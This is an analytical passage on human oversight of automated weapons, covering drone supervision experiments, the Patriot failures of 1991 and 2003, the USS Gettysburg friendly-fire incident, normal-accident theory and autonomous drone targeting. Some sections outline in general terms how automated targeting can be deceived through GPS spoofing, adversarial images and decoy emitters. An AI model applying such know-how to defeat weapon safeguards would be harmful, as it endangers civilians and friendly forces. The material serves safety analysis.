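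The veto group did best on several measures, but its drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A force that looked only at average performance would choose the veto without noticing these errors. Each arrangement had only three volunteers, so the experiment is better evidence that this trade-off can happen than of how large it is.

The group with suggestions did worst, which the researchers had not expected. The display showed possible trouble several minutes ahead, and volunteers kept adjusting the schedule to avoid it. Meanwhile, they neglected drones that needed help immediately. Software can therefore overload people by giving them more problems to solve, even if each suggestion is reasonable.

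Other experiments favoured approval. Heath Ruff and colleagues found that operators controlling up to four drones had better situation awareness, better performance and more trust with approval than with a veto. The two results are compatible if approval works well while the operator can keep up, and a veto starts to work better as the number of actions grows.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues thought that letting a system act unless its operator vetoes the action could suit the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, but could be dangerous in military command. Shutting down a healthy reactor loses some electricity, while leaving a failing one running could be a disaster, so it is sensible for the system to act if the operator doesn't answer. But when a target is uncertain, attacking without an answer may kill someone who should not have been a target.

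### How many systems can one person supervise?

Engineers studying ground robots had already devised a simple estimate, called fan-out, based on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance.

Suppose that a drone can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The operator deals with the first drone and has 90 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough to deal with six others at 15 seconds each, so the total is seven:

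capacity = (NT + IT) / IT = (90 + 15) / 15 = 7

With seven drones, the operator is busy for the whole of every 105-second cycle, far above the 70 per cent at which performance had deteriorated in experiments. Five drones would take 71 per cent of the operator's time and four would take 57 per cent, so four is safer even on these ideal assumptions.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used the drone experiment to add what the estimate left out, which was waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They added this time to the interaction time:

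capacity = NT / (IT + wait) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds, it uses up 30 seconds instead of 15. The operator can then deal with three others in the 90 seconds, so the total falls to 90 / 30 + 1 = 4 drones.

The waits in the experiment were longer than that. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, though people varied a great deal. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for working out and entering a solution. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target. Others let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

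The waits cut estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of software support, when the estimates used the volunteers' actual times from the harder session. Even the group with the veto, whose operators had the least to do, had a 36 per cent reduction. Faster screens and quicker commands would shorten the interactions but would not help an operator who did not know that a drone needed attention.

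The revised formula is still rough. It treats each second a drone waits as a second of the operator's time. That is reasonable for unnoticed problems, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded those only when the operator was doing nothing else. It is less reasonable for queues, because the operator spends that time on another drone, and the formula already counts that work. Crandall (2009) called neglect time and interaction time valuable but "not rich enough". Cummings and Mitchell offered their result as an upper limit on how many drones a person could control, not as an exact prediction.

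### What combat does to the estimate

The arithmetic works only if the drones are alike, need help at different times and behave much the same from one minute to the next. An enemy has good reason to disrupt these conditions. If jamming disrupts all seven drones at once, and each still takes 15 seconds to fix, the last one waits 90 seconds for help. If the fighting also cuts the time a drone can run alone from 90 seconds to 30, the operator can handle only three drones without counting any waiting time, and only two if each drone waits 15 seconds for help.

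Waiting may also do permanent damage. In the formula, a neglected drone performs poorly until the operator returns and fixes it. A real drone might be shot down or fire its weapon before the operator returns. The longest wait then matters more than the average, because a single late intervention can lead to deaths even if all the others were on time.

Operators in combat usually have to deal with different vehicles, answer superiors and follow several written chats. In the drone experiment, volunteers answered questions from a simulated commander as a secondary task, but all four drones were the same. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found almost no experimental evidence on mixed groups of vehicles, and warned that the variety of vehicles might limit operators more than the number.

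A more basic problem for human oversight is that the formula assumes a system in trouble will perform badly. A drone that has mistaken irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher may be on course, on time and in perfect working order, so by the formula's measure it needs no attention. If the operator also had to spend 60 seconds checking each target, the interaction would take 75 seconds instead of 15. The original formula would then give (90 + 75) / 75, or about two drones instead of seven. Any claim that one person can supervise a dozen weapons should therefore specify whether that person is keeping them on schedule or checking their targets.

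### From students and pilots to soldiers

The studies of overload tested people fairly similar to the intended users, such as Navy personnel and officer cadets, while the evidence on automation bias comes more from students and civilian pilots. The students had used the software for only an hour or two and lost nothing by being wrong. Soldiers might be more careful than these volunteers because they may be better trained, understand the consequences of a mistake more clearly and have to explain it to their officers afterwards.

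Expertise gives only partial protection, though. Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. In a 2023 experiment with mammograms, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the less experienced ones were more likely to follow them. These professionals were doing real parts of their jobs, so the effect is not limited to students. It may differ in strength among soldiers, and researchers have since begun to test soldiers and cadets directly.

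The effect is better established than its cause, and 2025 reviews of vigilance research still offered competing explanations. If operators look at the evidence but are reluctant to contradict the software, changing who has to justify a decision might help more than improving the display.

Machines also fail much more often in the laboratory than they should in service. An experimenter who has volunteers for only half an hour must make the machine fail several times to measure how often they miss a failure. The volunteers learn from these failures to be careful. A soldier whose system last made a serious error eight months ago hasn't had that practice, and may be more likely to miss the next one than the volunteers were.

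## Patriot missile failures and later air-defence errors (1991 to 2025)

During the 1991 Gulf War, a US Army unit called Alpha Battery was defending an air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, with Patriot, a system that combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. On 25 February, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a nearby barracks, killing 28 people and wounding 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery had been running continuously for more than four days, and it did not fire any missiles.

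### A third of a second at Dhahran

The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, traced the fault to the way Patriot's computer kept time. According to its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), once the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed signals only from that patch of sky, known as the range gate. The computer treated the object as a Scud if it appeared inside the gate, and discarded anything outside.

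The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, using registers (temporary stores for numbers) that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick came out about a ten-millionth of a second short. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

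0.0000000954 × 3,600,000 = 0.343 seconds

GAO's figures imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. It would cover 687 metres in that time.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said the system lost track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the shift grew steadily, it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours.

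The rounding error would have done little harm in the war Patriot's designers expected. They thought crews would use the system in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and would run it for only a few hours before moving on. After four hours, the gate for a target at that speed would have been about nine metres off. The error grew with running time and target speed. In the Gulf, crews kept the system in one place for days and used it against missiles more than twice as fast, which made the error larger.

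The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but the Israelis used them, and their data reached the project office on 11 February. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews were not running the system for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February, but never worked out how long the old one could safely run. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

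Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. By GAO's figures, two restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 30 per cent. Watching the console more closely would probably not have helped, because the crew could correct the fault by restarting but nobody had told them when to do it.

### Automatic fire becomes the default

Dhahran did little to shake the Army's confidence in Patriot. Operators must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless they stop it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and identification is harder. Its automatic mode also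 gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed because Scuds arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but Hawley says the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War "very full of itself" about the system. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers of automatic operation, but it had no effect. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. By then the Army had also cut its operators' training and was using less experienced crews.

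### Three errors in Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq led to three cases of fratricide, meaning a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. On the night of 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had based those criteria on the many such missiles found worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

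The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. This was a weak check, because the computer had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power loss that did not show in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the surrounding air traffic.

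The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed. The British board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal cites a separate US report that described the operators as newly trained. The British board considered them fully trained, but found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected how to recognise false alarms.

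Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* described another incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American F-16 and the jet attacked the battery's radar. The pilot made the last mistake, taking the radar for part of an Iraqi missile system. He presumably knew that a radar was tracking him and had to decide quickly whose it was. The public findings omit how the Patriot had classified his jet and how long he had to decide.

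The third case grew out of a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado. Commanders wanted a second check before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired.

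The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the PAC-3 hit a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. White died instantly (The Register, 2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. An Army board found that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley thought this finding relied on hindsight.

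### Crews, software and doctrine

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. At least eight engagements succeeded, and none of the missiles did any damage. Crews that hesitate over a real missile may die, which is a good reason to train them to fire early.

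Real missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Even if IFF had worked on 99% of them, 410 friendly flights would have lacked a working reply, against nine real missiles, so a missing reply on its own would have been very weak evidence of an attack. The system had to rely on speed and flight path to tell the difference, and in the Tornado's case the criteria were too broad. Patriot crews engaged only 11 targets in total, and two of them were friendly aircraft. For someone deciding whether to fire, that proportion is more useful than the tiny share of sorties lost, which was two in 41,000.

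The panel found that IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft shared far less information than people often assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, it criticised the Army for running Patriot largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control and aircraft to have safe corridors for the flight home.

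Accounts of these incidents often blame the crews' trust in the machine. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who diagnosed "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley similarly describes "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on" the automatic mode, but he attributes it to the Army as an institution. Talbert (2026) goes further in *The Triage Trap*, arguing that the crews trusted the computer over contradictory human observations. That doesn't fit the British findings on the Tornado, in which the crew's one quick check agreed with the computer and nobody who could have contradicted the computer was in direct contact with them.

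The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, since they acted on a wrong classification. Whether they trusted the computer too much depends on what they could have known about its accuracy, and they had been trained to trust it. The board was certain that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, and thought a delay probably would have. As the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament, "no single cause was to blame". The evidence against the tactical director in the F/A-18 case is stronger, because the director's order set off the launch. Even so, a system that fires a missile when ordered to get ready is badly designed, and whoever devised the standby arrangement should have seen the danger.

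Hawley mainly argues that the Army had produced crews who could not supervise the system. Training was short and consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Its purpose was to get soldiers certified for duty, and they passed by carrying out procedures correctly, so they had little practice with ambiguous tracks. Under its personnel rules, the Army then moved them to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if regulations require "positive human control". He had seen people satisfy that requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

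This stemmed from a belief that less skilled people can operate a more automated weapon. Hoffman, Sarter, Hawley and colleagues (2018) call this a myth in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, because operators take on the extra work of monitoring the automation. A Patriot operator has to understand how the computer classifies a track to know when it is likely to be wrong. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

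Hawley had been giving the same warning since 1992, so he had a stake in being right, and he does not compare crews with long and short training. But the British board made a similar criticism of the training. Hawley also reports that when later tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistake they had made in Iraq.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question a classification. By 2017, however, it had not made training much longer, and operators still changed jobs too soon. The Air Force had meanwhile barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This rule protected aircraft, but units often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. Hawley considers it luck that Iraq fired no more of these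 missiles.

### The Gettysburg and its own jets

The US Navy had taken a different approach with Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues note that Aegis can also fire automatically, but that the Navy prefers its sailors to make the decisions. Several sailors work on identifying each track and can do it manually. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might not be working and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer. If there was no time, they had to assume it was an enemy.

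On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two men in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and survived. A second missile passed about 100 feet from the other jet. The ship's displays showed the aircraft as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group with drones and missiles that night, after American air strikes.

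An inquiry found problems with nearly every source of information that could have identified the jets, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

| Source | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | A coded reply from each jet | The ship's equipment was malfunctioning |
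| Link 16, a data network | The jets' positions and identities | It had worked badly for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's radar | An unbroken track of each jet | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
| An E-2D radar aircraft | A second view from above | Its radar had a fault |
| The plan for the air strikes | The time and route of the jets' return | The Gettysburg had no part in the planning, and many of its crew did not understand the plan |

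The watch had also just changed, and the new team did not know about the IFF fault, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators blamed distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This overreliance differed from that of 2003, when Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from their system. The Gettysburg's crew misidentified the jets themselves because they trusted their equipment to mark any friendly jet as friendly. They made an omission error in not realising that the equipment was faulty.

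Some people recognised the mistake. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly symbols on what others had called a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that sailors did not challenge their superiors firmly enough.

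The inquiry blamed the ship's captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that it called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that other evidence available to him pointed to friendly aircraft. The case against him is stronger than the case against those who shot down the Tornado, because they could not have known that its transponder had failed, while he could have found out that the Gettysburg's IFF had repeatedly broken down and allowed for it.

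In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, objects to blaming one officer alone. He wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. He argues that the Navy gave the ship software with serious faults and did not tell the crew about them. He says messages carrying IFF replies and Link 16 identities sometimes got stuck inside the system. One operator identified the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that message also got stuck. Eyer adds that Aegis automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. If so, the final safeguard depended on the same IFF messages that were failing to get through.

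Navy officials later confirmed part of this, saying that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The inquiry did look beyond the ship, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk.

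Many of the problems the Defense Science Board criticised in 2005 remained in 2024. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems were unreliable, forces did not share a common picture of the sky, and returning aircraft had no working protection if their identification failed. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut their joint exercise from ten days to two, and one officer on the group's staff complained that they "never really got a chance to learn". The Navy blacked out many of the inquiry's conclusions, including any penalties, so outsiders cannot tell how far it has addressed the lack of joint training.

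## How autonomous systems produce effects nobody intended (2010 to 2026)

Several safeguards failed at once on the night the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, though its crew could probably have coped with any one of these failures alone. The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around such combinations. He argued that some systems will eventually have a disaster however careful everyone is, because nobody can foresee all the ways their parts might fail together. If he was right, this is a serious problem for weapons that attack without human approval, because one mistake can lead to another without any person acting in between.

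### Normal accidents

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, causing two cooling pumps to shut off. Emergency pumps started, but their water couldn't reach the reactor because somebody had left a valve closed. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

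Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not expect, as the seal affected the pumps. He called it tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have no time to work out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people usually have time to fix a problem such as a mix-up over exam rooms. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have what Perrow called a normal accident, which may be very rare but follows from the way the system works. Adding safety devices may not prevent it, because each device is another part that can fail, as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island.

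The theory is hard to test because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often. A plant that runs for 40 years without an accident doesn't contradict it.

A rival school studies organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, describes the school's main findings. Such organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, work hard to learn from failures, and let authority move up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. Researchers often cite the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines as examples. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the Scorpion, which did not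 have SUBSAFE certification. The drop in losses is too large to dismiss, though other improvements in submarines may explain part of it.

Scharre doubts that armed forces could extend this discipline to every autonomous weapon. Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents than American ones, and many countries and military branches could own autonomous weapons. *Machine Failing* argues that both theories are too narrow for weapons that depend heavily on software, and looks at how armed forces buy and develop them. A disciplined crew can check valves but can do little about a fault a programmer introduced years earlier, such as the clock error at Dhahran.

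In Scharre's account, a person in the loop loosens the coupling, because a weapon that must wait for approval can't go straight from one wrong attack to the next. Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that hunt radars, two of them hypothetical drones. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software.

| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time in the air | Wrong attacks if the software fails |
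| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM missile | Operator | About 4.5 minutes | At most one per launch |
| Harpy, which circles and searches | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | At most one per launch |
| Drone that asks for approval | Operator | Hours | One per mistaken approval |
| Autonomous drone | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The third row depends on the operator noticing that something is wrong. An operator with automation bias might approve several bad targets in a row. Scharre accepts that people in the loop did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft before anyone stopped it.

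### What testing can't find

Programmers leave an average of 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and very thorough testing can cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates, between 2,000 and 10,000 errors would remain, though most would do no harm.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions. A system with only 30 on-off settings has more than a billion combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take 34 years. Testers have to choose a sample, which can easily miss a rare failure. To be 95 per cent sure that a weapon attacks friendly aircraft in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, they would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a single mistake. A weapon that only just met that standard would still attack about 200 friendly aircraft in two million encounters. Two million encounters is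 plausible for a large war, since the Defense Science Board put Patriot's possible observations of friendly aircraft in 2003 in the millions.

These calculations also assume that conditions in the trials resemble those in the war. A weapon that passed its tests can still produce unintended results in four common ways.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Many image-recognition programs learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in use differ from those in the examples or in later tests. If the training pictures showed rocket launchers in daylight and hardly any farm trucks at dusk, the software has little basis for telling them apart at dusk, but it will usually still produce a label. The soldiers who found that one of Maven's algorithms got worse as the weather changed had encountered a mild form of distribution shift.

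A system's confidence figure may not warn the operator that a label is wrong. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre cites, Anh Nguyen and colleagues showed image-recognition networks patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, although they were generally about as good as people at identifying ordinary objects. Nguyen's team had created the patterns to fool the networks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens on a battlefield. But it does show a weakness in the common idea of sending only low-confidence labels to a human for checking, because the human would never see some of the worst mistakes.

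### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. A drone's satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals. If an enemy sends false signals, which is called spoofing, the receiver calculates a false position and the autopilot steers the drone towards the wrong place. A check for malfunctions would find nothing, because every part of the drone is working.

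Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), citing a Ukrainian ministry, describes drones that navigate by camera because electronic warfare in Ukraine often degrades or spoofs satellite signals. Their software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. False radio signals don't mislead this system, but it depends on the ground looking as it did in the stored images.

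Deception also makes test statistics less reliable. A test can estimate how often a failure happens by chance, but an enemy who discovers what causes it can try to cause it every time. A fault that appeared once in 10,000 trials may appear in most attacks. The enemy can do this without breaking into the software. For example, if a weapon reliably attacks anything that emits a certain radar signal, someone who knows this can place a transmitter that emits that signal beside a hospital.

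### The same flaw in every copy

The onboard computer systems of eight F-22 fighters shut down as the jets crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. According to Scharre, the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how crossing the date line would affect the software. Flying as a group gave no protection because all eight jets had the same fault. Eight human navigators probably would not have all made the same mistake at the same moment.

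A software fault at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, caused heavy losses within an hour. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the causes in its report of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012, Knight updated the program that sent its orders to the market, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that had once turned it on. Knight had also moved the part that counted completed trades in 2005 without retesting the old function, which could no longer detect when to stop.

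On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders repeatedly. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff soon saw huge holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring screen lagged and didn't show the limits, and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old function there too.

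While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, and lost more than $460 million. People supervised the system throughout and noticed the problem early, but they did not understand it, so their intervention spread the fault from one machine to all eight.

### Machines reacting to machines

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. According to the SEC's first explanation, one automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to those sales and to one another, and prices collapsed. Each program could follow its instructions and still contribute to a crash that no owner wanted.

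The cause of the flash crash remains disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader was at least "significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Other researchers found several causes. According to all the analyses Scharre reviewed, automated trading at least made the crash worse. If the charge was right, the crash also involved deception, because the trader exploited the predictable behaviour of other people's programs.

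Testing by one owner is unlikely to find such a problem. Competitors don't share their programs, so nobody can test them together before they interact in the market. Opposing armies don't share theirs either. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to one another and escalate a conflict before leaders can intervene.

The comparison with war has limits, because war is more dangerous in two respects. Regulators responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of these pauses occurred, and the market survived. War has no referee who can impose a pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

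In other respects, the comparison with trading programs exaggerates the danger. Those programs deal with one another thousands of times a second because their owners built them to. Missiles take minutes to arrive, drones run out of ammunition, and the weapons of two hostile countries may go years without meeting. A flash war is easier to imagine in cyberspace or missile defence than between patrol ships, and there is no documented case of a war starting this way.

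### The damage before a stop

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do before a person corrects it. For a faulty weapon, a simple version is:

wrong attacks = weapons × wrong attacks per weapon per minute × minutes to notice, decide and halt

Suppose a faulty drone carries eight missiles and attacks something it shouldn't every five minutes, or 0.2 times a minute. Its operators take 12 minutes to notice, five to decide what to do and three to halt it. In those 20 minutes, the drone makes 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong attacks. The table shows what happens if a hundred drones have the same fault.

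| Situation | Time to stop | Wrong attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One faulty drone | 12 + 5 + 3 = 20 minutes | 4 |
| A hundred faulty drones | 20 minutes | 400 |
| A hundred, but somebody notices after 2 minutes | 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 minutes | 200 |
| The same, but ten drones never receive the order to stop | 10 minutes for ninety drones | 180 + 80 = 260 |
| A hundred, and nobody notices | Until the missiles run out | 800 |

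Operators may notice a fault sooner in a large fleet, because there are more wrong attacks to see. In this example, noticing ten minutes earlier halves the damage, but the fleet still does 50 times as much as one drone did. The ten drones out of contact account for almost a third of the total in the fourth row.

Average accident rates do not show this risk. In a fleet of a hundred drones, each drone that fails might make four wrong attacks that day. If each drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, about one would fail daily, causing about four wrong attacks. If all hundred shared one fault with a 1 per cent chance of appearing each day, there would be no wrong attacks on about 99 days out of 100 and 400 on the other. Both fleets would average four wrong attacks a day, but a commander could manage the first by grounding a drone now and then, and would see no sign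 of the second fleet's fault until the day it killed hundreds of people.

The time it takes to notice an error is the hardest part to estimate. Knight's staff could see the firm losing money, but a missile crew may see only that a target has disappeared, as it would after a correct attack. In the farm case, the records showed a destroyed rocket launcher, so the error could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

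### Drones that finish an attack alone

On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar in Serbia, and one of them steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member turned the weapon into an empty field. People who later reviewed the video saw a church but could not positively identify a radar.

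That decision required a working video link, which drone pilots in Ukraine often lose because both sides jam the radio signals. Losing the link used to mean losing the drone. Now the pilot usually selects a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone stores the image, follows the target if it moves and steers the drone into it, even after contact is lost. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," the pilot said.

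Euromaidan Press described a video, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone stays locked on its target after the signal fails. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, AI targeting became common on small explosive quadcopters in 2025 and spread to longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense of selecting their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which covers drones on both sides, found that drones with this kind of vision still relied on people to tell targets apart. Like a homing missile, they fly the last stretch without help. The newer long-range drones are harder to classify. Euromaidan Press reports that they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, and that their software analyses live video to identify military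 equipment. If the software can choose a different vehicle from the one the planners had in mind, it is partly selecting the target.

Even when a person has chosen the target, nobody can change the decision once the link is lost. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses contact a kilometre from its target has 50 seconds left to fly, while the crew over Serbia needed only nine seconds to recognise a church and act. In those 50 seconds, a bus may pull up next to a targeted tank, or the tank may turn out to be a burnt-out wreck.

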